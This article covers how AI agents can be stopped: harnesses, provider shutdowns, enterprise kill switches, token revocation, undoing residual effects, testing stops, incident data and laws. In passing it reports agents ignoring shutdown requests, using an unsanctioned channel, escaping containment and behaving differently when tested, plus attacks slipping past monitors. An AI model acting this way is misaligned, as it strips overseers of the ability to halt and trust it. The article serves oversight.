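The argument rests on how these systems are built, and mostly on different companies usually running the harness and the model. If the provider cuts off the model while a script is deleting old backups, the script keeps deleting them. If the user ends the harness, the model keeps serving other people and any other agents the user has. Gemini CLI's workaround for its own blocked file tool is an example of the second row.

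Perez acknowledges that the list is incomplete. In the July intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a channel they were not supposed to have, and closing that channel would have been a seventh way to interfere with them. A home user has the same problem on a small scale if two agents pass tasks to each other through a shared folder or a group chat, because stopping one leaves its unfinished tasks where the other can find them.

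Processors are the least developed of the six places. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, which would need periodic renewal. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but the institute thinks that they need hardening against circumvention and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. The proposal concerns the most advanced AI chips, so it would not affect a small model running on an ordinary laptop.

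### A fully local agent with no network

Perez's claim is weakest for an agent whose harness and model both run on one laptop that stays offline during the task. All six places are then inside the laptop or plugged into it, and one person controls them. Shutting the laptop down stops the model, harness, tools and processor together. No server can restart the harness, and no remote service is still executing a list of instructions.

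As a statement about running programs, Perez's claim is wrong in this case. Perez describes a power cut as stopping only "the local execution environment", and a laptop that has never been online has no other environment. The claim holds up well for agents that depend on several companies, which are the agents Perez was writing about.

The claim is still partly true for a laptop without a network, because a shutdown doesn't restore the files the agent has changed. The agent may also have left a startup entry, so the owner still has to prevent it from restarting. An attached printer with its own memory may continue printing a document after the laptop is off, and an external drive keeps whatever the agent wrote to it.

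Many agents that run on a person's own computer don't meet the condition that the laptop was never online, because their users let them search the web or read their mail. Even five minutes online at the beginning would be enough for an agent to schedule an email or start a job on a server, and disconnecting the laptop afterwards would not cancel either.

An owner who can shut down the machine doesn't need the model to comply with stop requests. This applies even to small models like the Qwen model that ignored many such requests in the ShutdownMod tests.

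### What a provider can switch off

The largest stop of this kind so far happened in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, while only a small group of organisations had access to the less restricted Mythos 5. According to Perez, the US Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Access returned in stages and was complete on 1 July.

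Every agent that used Fable 5 lost its model that day, whether its harness ran in a data centre or on a laptop. No operating system could have stopped so many agents at once. But the stop affected harmless agents, such as one halfway through somebody's tax records, as well as dangerous ones. It also didn't end any harnesses, so a user could select another model and continue the same task.

Anthropic could do this because the models ran on servers it controlled. A provider can't withdraw a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without contacting its developer. The developer can take down the download page and change the licence for later versions, but existing copies keep working, even on offline computers, until their owners delete them.

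A more selective stop is possible inside a provider's systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks and stops model workloads, such as training runs, evaluations and data processing, across the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. It covers OpenAI's internal research, not agents on customers' computers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, reports OpenAI as saying that its public services are more centralised and already have their own ways to take models down and handle emergencies.

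The report also explains how a stop works:

1. A monitoring system, which uses a model to examine the reasoning and actions of the model at work, finds a possible problem. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
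4. It refuses the request, and the job gets no more output.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from the third step. To save time, the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions and may rely on that copy until it is refreshed. An agent that asks for a new step every two seconds could get about 17 more replies in that time. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate, but even then, refusing more output would not stop a command that the agent's harness has already started, as Perez points out about the first row of the table.

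Control Room also refuses all requests from frontier research jobs if it breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it. This design, which engineers call failing closed, is good for a stop because an agent gains nothing by disabling the mechanism. But a fault in Control Room also interrupts a lot of legitimate research. Such disruption may be why consumer services rarely fail closed.

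A provider's stop can fail like any other. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an automatic shutdown at OpenAI did not happen, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

The provider also has to notice that something is wrong. Axios describes how Anthropic tested the monitor it was using around the release of Claude Opus 4.6, with 40 simulated attacks and ten trials. Half of the attacks got past the monitor in every trial, and it caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed to be difficult and newer monitors may do better, but users can't rely on the provider to step in. Monitors are meant to detect dangerous behaviour, and an agent that is carefully archiving the wrong folder looks normal to the provider.

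Some provider stops leave the final decision to the user. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for long tasks that follows the whole session and looks for signs that the model is getting round a limit set by the user or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if it was a false alarm. This division of labour seems sensible for a personal agent, since the monitor can check every step, even while the user is asleep, and the user knows what the task was meant to be.

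### Stops for company-managed devices

A company with thousands of laptops can't send someone to each one to stop an agent. Several vendors released or announced central controls in the autumn of 2026, and most of these controls work by taking away something the agent needs.

In November the security company CrowdStrike (2026) introduced its AI Kill Switch. CrowdStrike describes it as a quick way to control access to AI models and a foundation for coordinated containment of agents later. The switch works at an AI gateway, a server that passes requests from a company's agents to the models. When security staff block an agent there, it can't get another reply from its model. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that controls on laptops and other endpoints, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers were still to come.

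Other descriptions make the product sound more powerful. Subin (2026), in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, reports that the switch is designed to stop rogue agents, keep them from relaunching and cut off their access to the company's network, and quotes an executive on killing a process "at the root". Subin also reports that the switch leaves the agent's code in place and uses connected gateways to cut the agent off from its models. CrowdStrike's own narrower description is safer to rely on. If it is accurate, a script already running on a laptop would continue, and so would an agent that uses a model on the laptop itself or reaches one without going through a connected gateway.

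The gateway is also new, and was still in an early test version when CrowdStrike launched Falcon Guardian, the product that contains it, on 1 September, according to EconoTimes' *Falcon Guardian Adds Runtime Controls to CrowdStrike’s AI Security Tools* (2026). A person has to decide when to cut an agent off and when to reconnect it. This avoids needless automatic stops, but it requires somebody to be watching.

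Microsoft's plans focus on restricting agents while they work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) summarises a security post that Microsoft published on 19 October. One control would limit an agent's permissions to its assignment and the time needed to complete it, and would never give the agent more authority than the employee responsible for it. Another would continually reassess risk using signals from the device, the network and the agent's activity. As the risk rises, the company could stop the agent from changing data but still let it read, or require a person to approve an important action. At the highest risk levels, the company could isolate or stop the agent.

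If an agent preparing a sales report starts altering the figures, removing its write access is better than stopping it completely, because the employee still gets the report. Removing write access works poorly against an agent that is leaking data, because the agent only needs to read the data and send it.

Staff also have to know that an agent exists before they can stop it. Microsoft is extending its discovery tools from 25 kinds of local agent to 60, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. Discovery depends on observed activity, not on installation alone, so an agent installed months ago and scheduled for the end of the year could go undetected until it runs.

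Salesforce's MuleSoft has a product called Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and that it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This range is useful because a company can begin by halting only the session that has gone wrong. MuleSoft says the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the vendor's own claim, and it can apply only to credentials that MuleSoft's software can block.

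### Tokens and how to revoke them

Blocking credentials is the only stopping method in this list that an ordinary user can also apply to an agent on somebody else's server. When a user connects an agent to a mailbox, they sign in and approve the connection, and the mail provider issues an access token that the harness attaches to every request. Access tokens usually expire after minutes or hours, so the harness often also gets a refresh token, which lasts much longer, to exchange for a new access token.

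Some services look up the token in a central record when a request arrives, so they detect a cancellation immediately. Others check only the issuer's digital signature and the expiry time, both contained in the token. This is faster because the service doesn't have to contact the issuer, but it doesn't detect cancellations.

Suppose a mail provider issues a one-hour token at 10:00, and the agent copies it to a small cloud job that is sorting old messages.

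| Time | What happens | Service that checks only signature and expiry | Service that also checks for revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The provider issues the token | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| 10:05 | The user ends the agent's process | Still accepts it from the cloud job | Still accepts it from the cloud job |
| 10:10 | The user revokes the agent's access | Still accepts it | Refuses it |
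| 10:59 | The cloud job makes another request | Still accepts it | Refuses it |
| 11:00 | The token expires | Refuses it | Refuses it |

Ending the process at 10:05 has no effect on the token in either column. Revoking it at 10:10 helps at once only if the service checks. After a revocation, the longest time for which the token may still work is

w = min(e, r)

where e is the time left until it expires and r is the time the service takes to learn of the revocation. Here e is 50 minutes. If the service never checks, the agent's cloud job has the full 50 minutes, and if it refreshes a list of revoked tokens every five minutes, the job has five at most. Control Room's 35 seconds is a delay of the same sort. So is the desktop agent's continued use of a file that it opened before the user changed the permissions, except that an open file has no expiry time.

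Okta, whose software manages sign-ins for other companies, instructs administrators to stop an AI agent by manually disabling its record, the application linked to it, and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but the ones it already has stay valid until they expire unless the administrator explicitly revokes them, so it may still have access. Suspicious behaviour doesn't trigger any of these steps automatically. Okta advises companies that need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the manual steps.

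An agent with a refresh token can keep its access past the expiry time, so the user has to revoke that access. The cloud job in the example could exchange its refresh token for a new access token at 10:55 and continue past 11:00. Removing the agent from the list of connected apps in the account's security settings normally cancels the refresh token. Changing the password does so only at some services. Some keys, especially those made for programmers, have no expiry date and work until somebody deletes them.

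It helps to create a separate token for each agent. When three programs share a token, revoking it stops all three, and people put off a revocation that will break something else. A short lifetime also limits the damage from a token the user forgets.

The key that a harness uses to reach its model is also a token, and revoking it can stop the agent. Someone whose desktop agent ignores messages from a phone, as Summer Yue's did, could open the model provider's website on the same phone and delete the agent's key. The harness's next request would then fail. This works only if the provider promptly rejects deleted keys and the harness cannot switch to another model. A command that is already running will still finish. Deleting the key is slower than ending the process at the computer, but faster if the user would first have to travel home.

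### What remains on other people's systems

When the processes have ended and the tokens no longer work, the agent can do nothing more by itself. But a halt at any of the six places does not change the effects the agent has already had elsewhere, some of which are still going on. Perez therefore calls these effects the blind spot of stopping.

| Residual effect | Can the user undo it? | How |
|---|---|---|
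| A mail rule that forwards messages | Yes, but copies already forwarded are gone | Delete the rule in the mailbox settings |
| An email scheduled for later | Yes, until it leaves | Cancel it in the mailbox |
| A job or rented server in the cloud | Usually | End it from the cloud account; charges so far remain |
| A new key or a shared folder link | Yes, for future use | Delete the key or link; assume that others have seen the contents |
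| A sent email | Rarely | Some services allow a few seconds; otherwise send a correction |
| Files deleted from online storage | Often, for a limited time | Restore them from the bin or an earlier version |
| A changed record in a shared document or database | If a history or backup exists | Restore it, taking care with edits other people have made since |
| A calendar invitation | Partly | Cancel it; the guests have still seen it |
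| An order | Often, before dispatch | Cancel it with the seller |
| A bank transfer | Sometimes | Contact the bank at once |
| A sale of shares | No | Buy them back at the new price |
| A public post | Partly | Delete it; copies may remain |
| Private data sent to another company | No | Ask the company to delete it |

The user should deal with the items in the first four rows first, because they can keep causing harm. A forwarding rule runs on the mail provider's servers without the agent or its token. If an attacker's hidden instruction made the agent create one, every new message will go to the attacker while the user restores deleted files. A key that the agent created may also still work after the agent's own token is revoked, so the user should check the account's keys and connected apps for any recent ones they don't recognise.

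Users often have a better chance of undoing an agent's action if they try soon. A seller can cancel an order more easily in the first hour than on the next day, and online storage permanently deletes files in the bin after a set number of days. With financial transactions, an agent can act faster than the user can respond. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and reversing the completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete. For an account like that, a broker-enforced limit on the size of each trade is more useful than a fast way to stop the agent.

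The user can't make some repairs alone. If the agent changed a price in a shared spreadsheet and a colleague then sent quotations based on it, restoring the old price doesn't correct the quotations, so the user has to tell the colleague. No stop control can find such consequences, though the agent's saved session may show where to look. Perez notes that a power cut can damage the logs, which is a reason not to cut the power if a gentler stop will do.

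### One agent or many

The owner of a device can end a local agent without anyone's help, even if the company behind it ignores support requests, disagrees that the agent is misbehaving or has gone out of business. But this stops the agent only on that device. If thousands of people run the same flawed agent with a downloaded model, each of them has to hear about the flaw and act on it, and some never will.

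A provider can stop many remote agents within minutes, including those whose owners are asleep. Users depend on the provider's judgement and monitoring, and mostly have to take its word that the agents have stopped. They also have to accept stops they did not want. For example, the people who lost Fable 5 in June had done nothing wrong, and most of them had no say in the dispute that led to its removal.

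For people who mainly want to be sure they can stop their own agent, a local harness with a remote model is probably the best of the four arrangements. The owner can end the harness and the provider can cut off the model, and neither has to wait for the other. The owner of a fully local agent can stop it more independently, but if they are away from the computer and have not set up remote access, nobody else can stop it.

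## Checking that a stop works

Ending the harness may not end the rest of the agent. Claude Code's stop command reported success while a process kept running, and the Mac's privacy settings can show an app as blocked from a folder that it can still read. A short test can reveal such faults before the agent has access to anything important.

### A rehearsal on harmless tasks

The test task should run for several minutes, leave a trace of each action and do no damage if the stop fails. For example, the user can ask the agent to start a script that moves copies of photographs from one folder to another, one per second. The agent should also start a background script that adds the time to a text file every second, and schedule a job that adds one more line half an hour later. To test revocation, the user gives the agent a token for a spare mailbox and access to a separate folder that contains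 nothing private.

1. List the running processes, startup entries and scheduled jobs before starting the agent. Make the same list again once the agent is working, to see what it has added.
2. Note the time to the second and issue the stop. Test a chat message, the harness's stop control and the operating system's command in separate runs, because otherwise it will be unclear which one worked.
3. Find the time of the last action, from the last photograph to move and the last line in the text file. The gap between the stop and the later of the two is the stopping time.
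4. Compare the process list with the earlier ones. Any process that arrived with the agent and is still there has survived the stop. Look again after a minute, in case a supervisor has restarted something.
5. Restart the device, sign in and compare the lists again. Once the scheduled job is due, check the text file for a new line.
6. Withdraw the folder permission and revoke the token, then try to use both as the agent would. The test has to run under the agent's account or app, because the user's own account may still have access. Some services accept a revoked token until it expires, so the user should repeat that request every few minutes until the service refuses it.

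If the photographs stop moving after two seconds but the text file keeps growing, the stop did not reach the background script. The user can then repeat the test with a stop that covers more processes, such as all those running under the agent's account.

A stop that works while the agent is waiting for its model to respond may fail while a script or a sub-agent is running, so the user should test it at different moments.

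### Why the agent's own report is not enough

If the agent replies "I have stopped", the reply shows that the harness is still running. An entry in the agent's log is not much better evidence of a stop. An operating system's audit trail is useful because the programs it covers cannot change it, whereas the agent writes its own log. For this reason, Li and colleagues list the agent's audit log among five problems for which no operating-system defence carries over.

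The agent is also an unreliable source for the time. In the same study, all three coding agents accepted whatever time a tool gave them. The user should therefore take the time of the stop from the device's clock and the time of the last action from the file system.

The email provider's response to the old token shows whether the agent can still access the mailbox. The agent's own report is less reliable, because it might say it has lost access when it has only stopped trying.

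A program that can write to a file can usually change the file's recorded time, so a hostile agent could falsify the times the file system reports. For a stricter test, a small program running under a separate account can record the folder's contents every second and save the results where the agent cannot write.

### What a slow stop costs

The damage between noticing a problem and halting the agent is the agent's speed multiplied by the delay. If an agent deletes five files a second and the user needs eight seconds to stop it, the cost is

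5 × 8 = 40 files

Suppose that the user spends two of those seconds deciding what to do and four reaching the right control, and that the processes take two more to end. The rehearsal's stopping time covers only the last two. The agent would still affect 30 files even if the processes ended instantly, so putting the control within easy reach may save more files than speeding up the software. It is worth timing the whole sequence, including any walk to the computer, and planning for the slowest attempt instead of the average.

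The calculation also leaves out the time before anyone notices. If the user glances at the screen once a minute, an average of 30 seconds will pass before they see the problem, and the agent will delete another 150 files in that time.

Nobody can react fast enough to prevent all of this, so it helps to slow the agent down or make its actions reversible. Perez suggests that the law could require a delay before certain actions become irreversible, such as holding a transfer before it settles or keeping a deleted file recoverable. The delay would apply only where the possible harm justifies it. Users can already do some of this by having the agent move files to the bin and save emails as drafts.

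### How many trials are enough

Five successful stops in five trials sound convincing, but a stop that works only 60% of the time would pass all five about 8% of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a true rate from a small sample, allows for this kind of luck. When all n trials succeed, the lower end of the 95% interval is

n / (n + 3.84)

where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. For five trials this gives 5 / 8.84, or about 57%, the figure that Li and colleagues give for their own five-run experiments.

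Even if a stop works in all n tests, its failure rate p may be above zero. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3 / n when n is large.

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The Wilson formula gives slightly different bounds, 43% for five trials and 1.3% for 300, because it is an approximation and allows for error in both directions.

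If 1% of stops fail, a person who stops an agent once a week would see a failure about once every two years. Showing that the failure rate is no higher than 1% takes 300 trials, or ten hours at two minutes each. That is too much to do by hand, but a vendor could automate the trials and run them overnight, restoring a virtual machine to the same snapshot before each one.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred repetitions of one easy task show very little about whether a stop works during a harder one. If a trial fails, finding out why is usually more useful than calculating a percentage, because the cause may be one that repeats. For example, a background process that the stop cannot reach will survive every time.

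### New versions and agents that recognise a test

These figures apply only to the combination of agent version, model, operating system and settings that the user tested. An update can change how the harness starts programs or which words it accepts as a stop command. OpenClaw changed its list of stop phrases within days of the inbox incident. A provider may also replace a model on its servers without changing anything on the user's device.

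After an update, the 300 earlier successes still give some reason to expect the stop to work, but they no longer put a bound on its failure rate. Repeating five trials is a sensible check for large faults. Five trials have a 97% chance of showing at least one failure if the new version fails half the time, but only a 23% chance if it fails 5% of the time.

An agent may also behave differently when it is being tested, as Mythos 5.2 appeared to do in some of Anthropic's audits. If a model obeys stop requests more readily when it suspects a test, even thousands of successful trials would be weak evidence that it will stop in normal use, because they all measure its behaviour under test.

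A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, and this problem is most serious for stops that depend on the model's cooperation. The kernel ends a process either way, but the model's earlier behavior may still differ. For instance, it may schedule a job only during real work. The user can reduce the difference by avoiding folder names like "stop-test" and by occasionally stopping the agent during ordinary, low-risk tasks.

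### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

A rehearsal can't show whether people use the stops they have. Perez looked for evidence of this in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms from AI systems. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents, and 80 of them were used to develop the questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400, using a summary and up to eight news reports for each.

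The models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled some of their disagreements personally and the rest by rules. The rules were fixed before the final results but after a preview of disagreements in 200 incidents.

AI was only incidental in 187 cases, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

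| Why there was no stop | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| The technology existed, but the legal or institutional authority to use it did not | 506 |
| The technology was missing | 126 |

In the other 241 incidents, the stop usually came from an institution, such as a regulator, a court or a company withdrawing its product. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped only 32.

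The 80% figure is not a failure rate for stop buttons. Many of the harms, such as a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, were over before anyone could react, and Perez did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include a stop that prevented harm.

The data are even less informative about agents on personal devices. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, and many of those were vehicles or robots. Something stopped 32% of these agentic systems, compared with 18% of the non-agentic ones. In 35 agentic cases, a stop was possible but absent. The missing element was technical in 30 of them, the reverse of the overall pattern, but only six of those 30 involved software agents.

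The number of unused stops, 340, is probably the most relevant figure for a device owner. It suggests that a working control helps only if somebody recognises the problem and feels entitled to act.

Using language models to classify the incidents adds uncertainty. Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models agreed, chosen mostly from the harder cases, and changed the classification in five.

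The weakest finding is that authority was missing more often than technology. Both models were instructed to classify harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Perez calculates that reversing the 78 disagreements settled by this rule would lower the share of legal gaps from 80% to between 68% and 77%. But each model cited the rule in its explanations for more than 300 of the 506 cases classified as legal gaps, so the result depends on the rule more than that range suggests.

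The 80% figure for incidents without a stop is more reliable. The share was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and it would rise to about 86% if the disputed cases were resolved the other way.

### What the rules ask for

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system while it is running.

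Requirements differ considerably across four texts: the EU's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, international guidance drawn up in Singapore in 2026, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), still a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. None specifically requires a measured test of a stop before an agent goes into use.

| Text | What it asks for | Legal force | Check that the stop works |
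|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A way for a human overseer to interrupt a high-risk system | Binding, with postponed dates | General testing duty, with no stopping time or failure rate |
| NIST framework, MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system | Voluntary | No specific test |
| Singapore guidance | Stops outside the agent's reasoning loop, from slowing it down to ending it | Voluntary | No specific test |
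| AI Kill Switch Act | The ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down | None unless Congress passes it | An audit after an emergency order |

Article 14(4)(e) calls for "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The supplier has to build this in and explain it in the instructions. Article 9 requires tests of high-risk systems against metrics chosen in advance. A careful supplier would include the stop button in those tests, but the Act doesn't specify how quickly or reliably it must work. Perez adds that the Act's chain of notifications doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

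These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them. They will now apply to systems for listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Most personal assistants will fall outside Article 14 even then, because an agent that sorts email or writes programs is not normally a high-risk system. The same agent could become one if a company sold it for ranking job applicants. The Act also exempts personal, non-professional use from the duties it places on users of high-risk systems, including the duty to suspend a risky one.

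NIST's MANAGE 2.4 covers all AI systems, so it could apply to a personal agent, but it is voluntary. Under it, the means of deactivation should be "in place and applied". Under MEASURE 2.6, another part of the framework, safety metrics should reflect, among other things, response times to failures. That comes close to the stopping time in the rehearsal, although NIST sets no target for it.

The Singapore guidance fits agents better. Under it, developers should build stops as system-level privileges that the agent cannot tamper with, and the organisations using agents should decide when to intervene. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. In a case study of OpenClaw, Singapore's technology regulator similarly recommends running the kill switch on a separate control system. A user could follow all this advice and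 still not know whether the stop takes one second or one minute.

According to Perez, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal policy from 2022, requires developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint. That time is an estimate rather than a measurement.

The American bill would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and that earned the company offering them to others at least $500 million in the previous year. It exempts anyone who operates such a system only for personal use. The bill could still affect a personal agent whose model runs on a covered company's servers, but only by cutting off the model.

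The bill would require verification only after a shutdown order. The Homeland Security Department could issue one after a serious incident, and the company would have to confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to check this through an audit, system data, an inspection or another forensic review. The bill would also require voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law and could include a test in advance.

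Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, on 23 July. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January, after which its supporters would have to reintroduce it. The bill might not have covered the intrusion into Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. That intrusion began in an internal test with an unreleased model.
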